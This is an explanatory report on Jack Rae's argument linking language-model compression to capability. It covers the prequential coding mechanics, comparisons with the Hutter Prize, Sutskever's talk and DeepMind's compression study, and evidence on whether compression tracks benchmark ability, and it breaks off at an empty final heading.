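# How Jack Rae's account of intelligence as compression has been received and criticised

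## What did Jack Rae claim, and how does the argument work?

Jack Rae, a researcher on large language models, gave a talk called "Compression for AGI" at Stanford University on 27 February 2023. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Rae connected the two through lossless compression, which encodes data in fewer bits while still allowing exact recovery of the original, as with a zip file. Rae argued that models that compress their training data better learn more general capabilities from it. Researchers have since cited the talk for claims ranging from a bookkeeping fact about training to the view that intelligence is compression.

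At the time, Rae led a team at OpenAI, according to his Stanford MLSys Seminar biography. Before that he spent eight years at DeepMind, where he led the large language model group. The group built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training). It also produced the Chinchilla scaling laws, the finding that developers had been training their large models far too little.

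The talk's abstract, which Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, sent to Stanford mailing lists, presents the link between compression and capability as a hypothesis "formed over 70 years ago" that large models are now "beginning to validate". That places the hypothesis before 1953, which fits Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 better than the origin given in Ren's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The dissertation starts in the early 1960s with Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours short programs that reproduce the data so far. The abstract also describes models with hundreds of billions of parameters as state-of-the-art lossless compressors. A model of that size is itself an enormous file, and most of the technical argument is about why the size of the file does not count.

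### From prediction to bits

Suppose a sender wants to pass a text to a receiver in as few bits as possible, and both have the same model, which assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. According to Shannon's theory, a symbol with probability p ideally takes −log2 p bits to encode. A symbol with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one of eight equally likely options. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits, and one with probability 0.001 takes about 10. The sender therefore needs fewer bits when the model gives higher probabilities to the symbols that actually occur. The number of bits needed to encode some data is its code length.

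No one can send 0.014 bits as a separate message. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1, using a model's predictions to produce a lossless code of nearly the ideal length. For example, if a model assigns the symbols a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so that a gets 0 to 1/2, b gets 1/2 to 3/4, and c gets the rest. To send b, the sender keeps only the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. The model then gives new probabilities for the next symbol, and the sender divides the remaining interval again. If the next symbol is a, again with probability 1/2, the interval from 1/2 to 5/8 remains. Its width, 1/8, is the product of the two probabilities, and three binary digits are enough to identify it. This matches the formula, which gives 2 bits for b and 1 for a. The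 receiver has the same model, so they can make the same divisions and recover each symbol by checking which part contains the number.

The ideal version of this procedure wastes no more than a couple of bits, however long the text is. Real computers have limited precision, which adds a little, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* that the overhead of their 32-bit implementation is negligible.

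Training a language model uses the same quantity. Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, the training program computes −log of the probability the model gave that token, then adjusts the weights to make this number smaller. The average of these numbers is the training loss. Programs usually use the natural logarithm, so dividing the loss by 0.693 converts it to bits, and a loss of 1.39 is 2 bits per token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so −log of that probability is the sum of the token losses. Converted to bits, this sum is the length of the text under arithmetic coding.

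So a better predictor gives a shorter lossless code. The reverse also holds, since a code that uses n bits for a continuation amounts to predicting it with probability 2^−n. This coding equivalence is a mathematical result, and it holds for a crude table of letter frequencies as much as for a large neural network.

### What the model itself costs

The receiver needs the model too. If the model's size didn't count, one could store the entire text inside the model and send nothing else. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* notes that the rules of the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing English Wikipedia, prevent this by counting the model's size against the entrant.

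The general principle in statistics is minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one with the shortest total length, counting both the explanation and the data encoded with its help. Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed a million times. The explanation "heads, 90%" takes a few bits to state and reduces the record of tosses to about 469,000 bits. An explanation that lists every toss leaves nothing else to encode, but it is a million bits long. The principle is a form of Occam's razor because a hypothesis that only memorises the data saves nothing.

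Taken to its limit, the principle leads to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs given data. The first million digits of pi look random in any statistical test of their frequencies, but a very short program prints them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. No procedure can compute this length for arbitrary data. One can only find an upper bound, which is the length of any program that prints the data, such as a compressed file together with its decompressor. So one can measure progress on the "path to optimal compression" that Rae's abstract mentions, but cannot, in general, confirm having reached the optimum.

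The obvious way to apply minimum description length to a large language model is to add the size of its weights to the size of the text encoded with them. By this measure, big models look like poor explanations of the text, because their weights alone take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes.

### Sending a text without sending the weights

Prequential coding avoids having to send the model's weights. The sender encodes each piece of data with the current model and only then trains the model on it. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) restates the argument as a theorem and credits the constructive proof to Rae.

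1. The sender transmits the training program, including the rule that sets the initial weights.
2. The sender takes the first batch of tokens, encodes it by arithmetic coding with the untrained model's probabilities, and transmits the bits. These are expensive. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a blind guess costs 16 bits each time.
3. The sender now trains the model on that batch, which changes the weights slightly.
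4. The sender encodes the second batch with the changed weights, trains on it, and carries on in the same way to the end of the text.

The receiver starts the same program and gets the same initial weights, which are enough to decode the first batch. The receiver then has the text the sender trained on in step 3 and can make the identical update. Both sides now have the same new weights, so the receiver can decode the second batch, and the process repeats until the receiver has the full text and, as a by-product, the trained model. The sender never transmits the weights, because the receiver rebuilds them from the training program and the text decoded so far.

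If each batch has B tokens and the average loss on batch t is L_t bits, the total length is

B·L_1 + B·L_2 + … + B·L_T + (length of the training program).

On a plot of training loss against tokens processed, the sum of the losses is the area under the curve. The program is tiny compared with the text, so this area is, for practical purposes, the code length. Two models can therefore finish with the same loss but give codes of different lengths, because the one that learned faster encoded fewer tokens at a high loss.

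The result holds only if the sender encodes every token before training on it, so the theorem covers a single pass through the data. The loss falls further on a second pass, but those lower values don't measure the length of a message, since the receiver already has the text. The sender and receiver must also compute exactly the same probabilities. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Even a tiny difference in a probability moves the boundaries of the intervals, which can make the receiver decode a wrong token and garble everything after it.

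The receiver also has to repeat the whole training run to read the message. Description length counts bits and ignores computing time, which is reasonable for a theoretical measure but makes the method impractical as a file format at this scale. People do build smaller compressors that work this way. Gu and colleagues trace the idea to work on text compressors, including Fabrice Bellard's NNCP of 2019, and credit Rae with using it to interpret what the training of language models achieves. It is more practical for the sender and receiver to both start with a finished model. The University of Washington's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a compressor of this type, which stores the rank of each actual token in the model's list of candidates, usually a small number, and restores the text by running the same model over the same context. The files are small for anyone who already has the model, but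 for anyone else the size of the model has to be counted too.

How far a model compresses its data depends heavily on how the compressed size is calculated. The round numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements or figures from Rae. Suppose a model is trained on one trillion tokens of 4 bytes each, or 4 terabytes in all. It has 65 billion parameters, like the largest LLaMA model that Meta released in the month of the talk. Its loss averages 2 bits per token over training and ends at 1.8.

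| What the sender transmits | Encoded text | Weights | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw text | 4,000 GB | none | 4,000 GB | 1 |
| Prequential code (2 bits on average) | 250 GB | none | 250 GB, plus the program | 16 |
| Final model, 2 bytes per weight (1.8 bits) | 225 GB | 130 GB | 355 GB | 11.3 |
| Final model, half a byte per weight, if the loss stays at 1.8 | 225 GB | 32.5 GB | 257.5 GB | 15.5 |

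The prequential code uses an extra 25 GB for the early stretch of training, when the model predicts poorly, but avoids storing 130 GB of weights. As the last row indicates, that advantage nearly vanishes if the weights can be stored more coarsely without harm. It grows again with the size of the model. Ten times as many parameters at 2 bytes each would take 1,300 GB before any text is encoded, while the prequential total depends only on how well the larger model predicts as it learns. Gu and colleagues say they prefer the training view because it agrees with the scaling laws, the regular pattern by which larger models reach lower losses, whereas adding in the weights conflicts with that pattern.

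Compression ratios also depend on the baseline. Gu and colleagues compare the code with guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary, while the table uses raw bytes as the baseline. By their definition, the prequential code in the table would have a ratio of 8 with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

### What follows for capability and intelligence

The coding equivalence and the prequential construction would hold even if a model with an excellent code length were useless for every other purpose, so they establish nothing about intelligence. Rae's abstract adds the empirical claim that models that compress their source data better "resultantly learn more fundamental and general capabilities from it". This report calls it the capability claim. The word "resultantly" makes it a causal claim. Evidence against it would include two models with equal code lengths on the same data but very unequal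 abilities, or a drop in code length that came entirely from trivia.

A stronger thesis is the identity claim, that intelligence is compression and nothing more. Ren's dissertation reads Rae this way, summarizing him as holding that the ability to compress is a synonym for intelligence rather than just a correlate of it. The abstract does not go that far. The word "intelligence" occurs only in the title, as part of the abbreviation AGI, and the preposition "for" there suggests that compression is a means. The difference matters for criticism because an example of intelligence that has nothing to do with compression would refute the identity claim but not the capability claim.

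Rae also promises in his abstract to discuss "persistent limitations". Some limits follow from the coding scheme itself. A code length depends only on the data being compressed, so facts that nobody recorded in the corpus have no effect on it. Every bit also counts equally. To reproduce a photograph exactly, a model has to encode the sensor noise as well as the faces, and both add to the code length. Lossy compression, which reconstructs the data only approximately, could discard the noise, but someone would first have to decide what counts as noise.

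### Who took the talk up by name

The papers that cite Rae borrow different parts of his argument. Li and colleagues borrow the link between compression and generalisation, meaning performance on data a model was not trained on. In their introduction, they cite Rae and a DeepMind paper for the claim that the two are "strongly correlated". In their background section, they write that the same two sources argue that the abilities are closely related. The second wording is safer, because the abstract of Rae's talk describes a hypothesis that is still being validated. Building on this link, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on text, code, images and sound from 83 months between 2017 and 2023. Their measure differs from the area under the training curve because they compress with finished models and do not count the weights. To guard against memorisation, they included material that appeared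 after the models' training data ended.

Gu and colleagues tried to make the area under the curve as small as possible by searching for the best weighting of training examples at every step of training. With that weighting, a two-layer model with about 1.7 million parameters, trained on simple stories, reached the ordinary run's final loss 2.41 times sooner. Their setup departs from the theorem because they trained for many passes and measured loss on examples outside the training set, and they concede that applying the compression reading to it is "not entirely rigorous". The models are also tiny, because the search takes so much computation. In support of the training view, Gu and colleagues also cite the observation that larger models tend to outperform smaller ones even at equal final loss, as one would expect if the whole curve matters. This is weak support, because the paper they take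 the observation from attributes it to the implicit bias of training, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well, and that explanation does not need code lengths.

Ren uses Rae's talk to connect compression with simplicity. In Ren's account, Rae offers the area under the loss curve as a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, so that learning speed, which can be measured, replaces a quantity that can't be. Ren then asks why networks learn simple, regular patterns first, and proposes that examples of a regular pattern pull the weights in compatible directions, so learning one makes the model more confident about the others, while examples of an irregular pattern pull against each other. Ren also infers from better compression that the model has learned a mapping of lower Kolmogorov complexity. This inference is loose, because a short prequential code bounds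 the complexity of the data rather than the mapping, and a model can shorten that code by becoming more complicated itself if its predictions improve enough.

In a footnote, Ren also warns that optimising learning speed directly "can be risky due to Goodhart's Law", the rule that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The footnote gives no example, but a developer who wants a smaller area under the loss curve could choose more repetitive text, which would make the loss fall faster while the model learned less. Fixing the corpus in advance prevents this, and measuring the loss on separate examples, as Gu and colleagues did, partly prevents it. The chosen text may still be a poor proxy for the abilities people want. To strengthen the preference for simple patterns, Ren trains a succession of models, each on the outputs of the one before, instead of optimising the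 loss curve directly. The patterns that are quickest to learn are then the most likely to survive.

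## How does the claim compare with the Hutter Prize, Sutskever's talk and DeepMind's paper?

Three other efforts are closely related to Rae's argument. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people for compressing Wikipedia. In an August 2023 talk, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data works. A month later, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested DeepMind's language models as compressors. The talk and the paper make parallel arguments and are not replies to Rae. All of these rely on the coding equivalence, but they count different things in the compressed size. Depending on what is counted, the same language model shrinks a Wikipedia file to a twelfth of its size or makes it 140 times larger.

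### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, set up the prize to encourage intelligent compressors as a path to AGI. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that compressing data means finding regularities in it, which is hard, so a program that beats the record probably has to be smarter than its predecessors. In the prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter illustrates this by removing twelve words from a passage about web documents. Matching patterns is enough to restore "HTML" and "XML". Restoring "represented" takes some English grammar, and restoring "two" takes counting, because the passage goes on to list two items. However, Hutter does not equate intelligence with compression. He describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and names both compression and utility maximisation as key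 to a formal definition.

Hutter Prize entrants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006. Their score is the combined size of the compressor and an archive that unpacks itself, so hiding the text in the decompressor gains nothing. The rules also limit programs to 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk and about 50 hours on the test machine. They forbid graphics processors (GPUs), the chips people usually use to train neural networks.

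Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the Hutter Prize record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix, and the record still stood in April 2026. That is 0.89 bits per character, and only 5% below the best result of July 2019. Hutter estimates that humans might compress the text to 75 MB, based on Shannon's experiments on how well people guess the next letter.

It isn't clear how much understanding the records reflect. About a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and other markup. Fraser (2026) points out in *The Hutter Prize* that entries often exploit this formatting, and that nobody knows whether the winners learn meaning, grammar or just layout. Hutter replies that the remaining three quarters is natural language, which is hard to compress whatever else the file contains. His point makes it plausible that the best possible compressor would need understanding,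 but it doesn't show whether the last few per cent of improvement came from understanding or from exploiting the formatting.

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern makes a different criticism, that the rules exclude the large models that have driven progress in AI. Suppose one model is 1 terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model compresses better overall only on more than 800 terabytes of text. Enwik9, the text used for the prize, is only 1 GB. The record compresses it to less than 111 MB, so even a model that predicted every byte perfectly would lose if its weights took up more than that. At 2 bytes per weight, that limits a model to about 55 million parameters.

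However, the size rule only excludes pretrained models. Hutter points out that an entrant can instead submit an untrained network, which takes little space to describe, and use prequential coding, as in Rae's argument. In this case, the time limit and the ban on GPUs keep large networks out.

### Compressors that train on the file

Fabrice Bellard's nncp works in this way. Bellard explains in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (2019) that the best compressors of the time used neural networks mostly to mix statistics from many hand-coded models, whereas he used neural networks alone.

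Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the combined size of the compressed enwik9 file and the decompressor, without the prize's hardware limits. In March 2026 nncp was first with 107,261,318 bytes, about 3% less than fx2-cmix at 110,351,665. The prize total for fx2-cmix is higher because it includes the compressor. But nncp took about 67 hours to compress the file and as long to decompress it, and it relies on a GPU, so it could not win the prize. Its second version had 56 million parameters, which would take up 112 MB at 2 bytes each. That is more than the entire compressed file, so sending them would have doubled the total.

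A comparison of nncp, which learns from the file as it compresses, with *ts_zip*, which uses a pretrained language model with 169 million parameters, suggests that learning from the file helps more when the file is long. ts_zip compresses the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file to 13.8 MB, against 14.9 MB for nncp. On the full billion bytes, nncp gets down to 106.6 MB, against 135.4 MB for ts_zip. These figures exclude the decompressors and ts_zip's weights. The networks differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect these results if nncp predicts poorly at first and keeps improving, while ts_zip starts out trained on English and learns little more.

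He (2026) combined the two approaches in *tufazip*, which compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes with a network of 163 million parameters. It starts from a smaller pretrained model, compressed to 4.33 MB and counted in the total, and learns the rest from the file. In September 2026, tufazip took second place on Mahoney's benchmark, ahead of nncp. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that by November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat that score, though none used a neural network alone. Downing also reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week. Even within the prize's limits, a few pretrained weights can be worth their size. *cmix-obias*, a newer submission that builds on fx2-cmix, includes 23,002 bytes of them.

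These programs show that Rae's accounting works in practice and can produce very small files. They do not test the capability claim, because Mahoney's benchmark records size, time and memory but not what else the networks can do.

### Sutskever's argument from shared structure

Sutskever gave his talk, "An Observation on Generalization", at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. It starts with a puzzle about unsupervised learning, which means learning from data without labels. Supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, has a guarantee. Suppose a learner chooses among a finite set F of functions using n independent examples, and the test examples come from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's error rate on the test distribution exceeds its training error by no more than

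√((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

So low training error implies low test error once there are enough examples. The size of the model matters because ln|F| is, apart from the choice of units, the number of bits needed to specify a function in F. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^16,000 functions. With a million examples, the gap between its training and test error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for δ = 1%.

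Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because the training objective differs from the goal. A developer trains a model to predict text but wants it to translate or answer questions, and the theorem doesn't connect the two. If the unlabelled data were random noise, for example, predicting it would not help with anything.

Sutskever imagines compressing two datasets together: X, a large collection of unlabelled text, and Y, the data for a task one cares about. Apart from a small overhead, a good compressor should need no more bits to compress X and Y together than it needs to compress them separately, since it can reuse any pattern it found in X when it encodes Y. If X and Y compress to 100 MB each separately but 160 MB together, the compressor has found 40 MB of shared structure. Unsupervised learning on X is useful for Y to the extent that this structure exists and the learner finds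 it.

Sutskever uses regret to describe how well a learner does this. Regret is how much worse the learner does than it would with the best possible use of X. A learner with low regret has extracted nearly all the help that X can give with Y. This is weaker than the supervised guarantee, because if X has nothing to do with Y, a learner can have no regret and still be no better at the task.

The ideal learner would achieve the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X as input. For any computable compressor C,

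K(Y|X) ≤ (code length of Y under C, given X) + (length of C) + constant.

The shortest program therefore does at least as well as any other method, apart from the bits needed to describe that method. Sutskever's theory counts the compressor's size, but as a fixed amount that matters less as the data grow. Since no one can compute K(Y|X), he uses neural networks as an approximation. A network's weights determine what it computes, much as code determines what a program does, so by analogy training can be seen as a search over programs. But gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes that reduce the loss, and nothing guarantees that it will find the shortest program or come close.

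In practice no one feeds an entire training corpus into a model as the condition X, so Sutskever moves from K(Y|X) to compressing everything together. This amounts to ordinary training on all the data, provided that the model does not overfit. Yegon Kim objects that the conditional form is then an unnecessary detour. The mathematics supports this. Up to a logarithmic term,

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X),

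and K(X) is a property of the data that no learner can change. A joint code close to the minimum must therefore already make nearly full use of X when encoding Y. The conditional form is still useful for explaining what one wants from unsupervised learning, but the recommendation to compress everything does not depend on it.

An audience member raised another objection, about the order of the data. In the ideal theory, order hardly matters, because K(X) + K(Y|X) and K(Y) + K(X|Y) are nearly equal. For a learner with limited computing time, it can matter a great deal. Suppose the data consist of pairs of large prime numbers and their products. If the primes come first, a model that can multiply needs almost no extra bits to encode each product. If the product comes first, the model has to factor it to predict the primes, which may be far too slow. In real training, too, changing the order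 of the text can change how quickly a network learns, and therefore its prequential code length. Sutskever's appeal to Kolmogorov complexity does not establish how close a real network gets to the ideal.

As evidence, Sutskever offered Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment by Mark Chen and colleagues. They trained networks to predict images pixel by pixel, without labels, and then trained a simple linear classifier on the networks' internal activations. Networks that predicted pixels better also gave better classification, and one reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Sutskever chose images because the success of text models has a simpler explanation. The web contains many questions followed by answers, so a model that imitates web text will answer questions too. The result fits the capability claim, but it is a correlation, and larger networks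 and longer training improve both prediction and classification. Sutskever also acknowledged that compression does not explain why a linear classifier is enough to identify the categories.

### What DeepMind measured

Delétang and colleagues, who include Hutter, measured compression directly. They combined language models with arithmetic coding and kept the weights fixed, so the models could adapt only to the data in their context. The test data were 1 GB each of Wikipedia text (enwik9), greyscale patches from ImageNet photographs, and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. They tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models and small networks that they trained on the first 100 million bytes of enwik9. The language models received the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of raw size. For the conventional programs (gzip, LZMA2, PNG and FLAC), the results are for whole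 files.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
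| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest Chinchilla model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. PNG's figure is 58.5% and FLAC's is 30.3%, so Chinchilla compresses better than both on either set of figures. This is surprising because it was trained mainly on text. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the input without changing the weights. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

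PNG and FLAC are fairly weak baselines. The general-purpose compressor LZMA2 beat PNG on images and FLAC on audio when it could use the whole file. Delétang and colleagues first described Chinchilla's rates as "state-of-the-art" and later as "competitive", which fits the evidence better. The Wikipedia result needs even more caution because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The 8.3% rate may partly reflect memorised text, which the Hutter Prize accounts for by including the decompressor's size in the total.

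The ranking reversed once Delétang and colleagues counted the weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 GB, while the data it compressed was 1 GB. In tests on smaller networks, they found that each dataset has a best model size, which grows with the dataset. Beyond that size, extra parameters take up more space than they save.

Delétang and colleagues also used the equivalence between prediction and compression in reverse, turning gzip into a generator that favours whichever continuation adds least to the compressed file. Given half of each row of an image, gzip produced much noisier completions than Chinchilla, though neither set was coherent. The researchers caution that, in theory, a good compression rate does not strongly guarantee good samples. This usefully qualifies the capability claim, even though they favour the compression view.

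The paper does not cite Rae's talk. The only work by Rae among its references is the 2021 paper on Gopher.

### Different charges for different questions

The accounts treat a model with 70 billion parameters very differently.

| Account | Data to compress | What counts besides the encoded data | Cost of the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rae | The model's own training text | The training program | No charge for weights, but early predictions are expensive |
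| Hutter Prize | enwik9 | Compressor and decompressor | 140 GB if pretrained; far too slow to train within the limits |
| Mahoney | enwik9 | Decompressor | 140 GB if pretrained; no charge for weights learned from the file |
| Sutskever | All datasets together | The compressor, as a fixed cost | No explicit charge, if the model does not overfit |
| Delétang and colleagues, raw rate | 1 GB of text, images or speech | Nothing | No charge |
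| Delétang and colleagues, adjusted rate | The same 1 GB | The weights | 140 GB |

Rae leaves the model's weights out of the compressed size, while DeepMind's paper counts 140 GB for them, because the two are sending different messages. Rae's message is the training corpus itself, from which the receiver rebuilds the weights, so including them would count the same information twice. Delétang and colleagues send 1 GB of data that did not produce the weights. The receiver can't rebuild Chinchilla from that data, so the sender has to supply the model. Sending the original training corpus prequentially would take even more space, hundreds of gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues mention prequential coding as an alternative to their method.

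Counting the weights also matters less as the data grow. On text like enwik9, Chinchilla's output is smaller than LZMA2's by 14.7% of the original size, so the difference would offset its 140 GB of weights after about 950 GB of text. DeepMind trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 5.6 terabytes at 4 bytes per token. For that much text, the weights would add only 2.5% of the original size to the compressed total.

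Gwern would stop counting a model's weights towards the compressed size. To prevent memorisation, he would test models on Wikipedia edits made after their submission, with a fixed limit on computing power. Entrants would also see the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them. Li and colleagues had already guarded against memorisation in a similar way, by compressing material newer than their models' training data. Such a test measures how well a finished model predicts unseen text instead of the shortest total description of a file, and that is closer to what users of a language model care about.

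## Does better compression bring ability, understanding and reasoning?

If Rae's capability claim is right, models that compress text into fewer bits should also do better on other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models and found that performance on other tasks rose almost linearly with compression. They started from Hutter's version of the idea, so their study is a parallel test rather than a reply to Rae.

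### Code length and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues tested three areas, using separate text for each: 131 million characters of web pages for knowledge and common sense, 98 million characters of mostly Python code for programming, and 101 million characters of mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. All the text dated from June to October 2023, so the models were less likely to have trained on it. For each model they calculated bits per character, which is the code length divided by the number of characters. Bits per token would have been an unfair comparison because models split text into tokens of different lengths. They did not include the size of the model's weights in the code length.

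They then averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks, which ranged from trivia to programming exercises and school mathematics. The Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, with −1 and 1 meaning a perfect fit. Between bits and average score, it was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 in each area. It was negative because models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. A line fitted to the results predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, and rewording a prompt can change a score by that much. The overall figure covers 19 models at most, since the 12 models that specialise in code or mathematics were tested only in their own area.

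The relation between compression and benchmark scores depends on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired the mathematics benchmarks with web pages, or the knowledge benchmarks with code. For MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they used textbooks instead of web pages. When models solved mathematical word problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted the scores better than compression of either alone. So how well a model compresses a text is a good guide to its ability in that text's subject, which is narrower than the "general capabilities" in Rae's abstract.

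Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with text from after the models' training data ended. Meta's LLaMA-7B compressed Wikipedia articles as they stood between 2017 and 2022 slightly better than Mistral-7B did, to 7.42% of their original size against 7.53%. On the 2023 versions Mistral did better, at 7.64% against 7.75%. Mistral also scored higher on MMLU, at 60.1 against 35.1. Only compression of the newer text therefore ranked the two models in the same order as MMLU, though Mistral came out seven months after LLaMA and may have trained on some of the newer articles.

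Among seven models of this size, the ranking by compression of 2023 code matched the ranking on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, except that two adjacent models swapped places. The ranking by compression of 2023 research papers matched the MMLU ranking less closely. InternLM-7B came fourth on MMLU but last on compression of the papers.

A model can be good at language and still compress images badly. Llama-2-70B, one of the study's best text compressors, nearly doubled the size of image data, while DeepMind's Chinchilla had roughly halved it. Li and colleagues entered each byte as a special token that may have been rare in the models' training data, which could explain much of the gap.

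### What the correlation leaves open

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an average benchmark score is only a proxy for intelligence. They cite a finding by the developer DeepSeek that adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on multiple-choice benchmarks by more than 10 points but left trivia scores unchanged. In mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen models scored above the line, and the researchers excluded these models from the correlation after finding signs that they had trained on benchmark questions. DeepSeek's coding models also scored well above the line, and the researchers suspected task-specific training data but could not confirm it. All the benchmark inputs were short, so the scores are weak evidence of how models would handle long projects.

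Part of the correlation may also come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues gave each model the question without the options, then took the option it rated most probable as its answer. This tests text prediction, which bits per character also measures. The programming benchmarks are better evidence in this respect because the model has to write working code.

A correlation across finished models also does not establish that compression causes ability. As with Sutskever's Image GPT example, larger networks and better training can improve both. Training works by reducing code length, so the link is hardly an accident. But many changes to the weights reduce code length, and the correlation does not show which of them bring ability. Comparing models with equal code lengths would be a better test. Larger models tend to do better at equal final loss, which suggests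 that a finished model's code length does not fully account for its ability.

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, in which developers teach a base model to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, because post-trained models no longer predict arbitrary text. A model trained to answer briefly and politely will give lower probabilities to a rambling forum thread, so its code length for web text goes up while it becomes more useful. This would break the correlation between code length and test scores, but it wouldn't refute the claim that better compression makes base models more capable. A better test is whether the base model's code length predicts scores after post-training. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that it does, but only for LLaMA models on mathematics.

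### Is a model a blurry copy?

In February 2023, shortly before Rae's talk, the writer Ted Chiang published an essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a lossy format, meaning that it shrinks photographs by discarding fine detail. Chiang argued that a chatbot likewise keeps only an approximation of the text it trained on, and that this does not amount to comprehension. He granted, however, that a program would have to learn the rules of arithmetic to compress a large collection of sums very well.

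In a file of a million additions of random five-digit numbers, the two numbers on each line take up about 33 bits, which no compressor can reduce. A compressor that treats the answer as unrelated to them needs another 17 bits per line, or about 2 MB over the whole file. One that can add doesn't need to store the answers, and the instructions for addition take up a few hundred bytes at most. Chiang and Rae agree on this, but they disagree about whether language models have learned such rules from ordinary text or only an approximate version of its wording.

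The AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion from it. He treats compression as replacing one probability distribution with another that takes less space to describe. The two never match exactly, so some things that were likely in the original disappear, and some that never occurred become likely. In a photograph, these additions are defects. In a language model, they may be false statements, but they may also be good sentences that nobody had written before, which Cho identifies with generalisation. He thinks the useful question is which ingredients of training lead to the good kind of mismatch. His reply shows that lossiness is not in itself an objection, but it does not show that a model understands anything, since his definition fits JPEG just as well.

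Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, go further and argue that models learn by discarding information. They use a theory called the information bottleneck, which compares how much an internal representation retains about the input with how much it retains about the output. In this theory, the best representation drops whatever does not help to predict the output. For example, "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" are followed by the same word, so a model can drop the difference in phrasing. They found that training on text brings models close to the theoretical limit, and that how close a model came to it predicted its benchmark scores, even across model families.

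Conklin's explanation, in the companion essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, is that discarding detail puts inputs with similar uses close together. A new prompt then lands near others for which the model already has sensible continuations. This weakens Chiang's inference from lost detail to missing comprehension, because losing the right detail may be how a model comes to handle new cases. Conklin and colleagues' finding is a second correlation between compression and ability, but it does not replicate the first, because they measured information inside the network, whereas Huang and colleagues measured the code length of outside text.

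A lossy copy of the web can also drive a lossless compressor, because the compressed file contains more than the model. Suppose a text reads "the meeting is on Tuesday", and the model gives each of the five working days a probability of 1/5. On its own, the model will produce a plausible weekday that is probably wrong, which is the blur Chiang had in mind. With arithmetic coding, the sender uses about 2.3 bits to specify Tuesday, and the receiver recovers the sentence exactly. The weights hold the regularities and the extra bits supply the rest, so the compression can be lossless even if the weights are a very incomplete record of the text.

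### Compression and understanding

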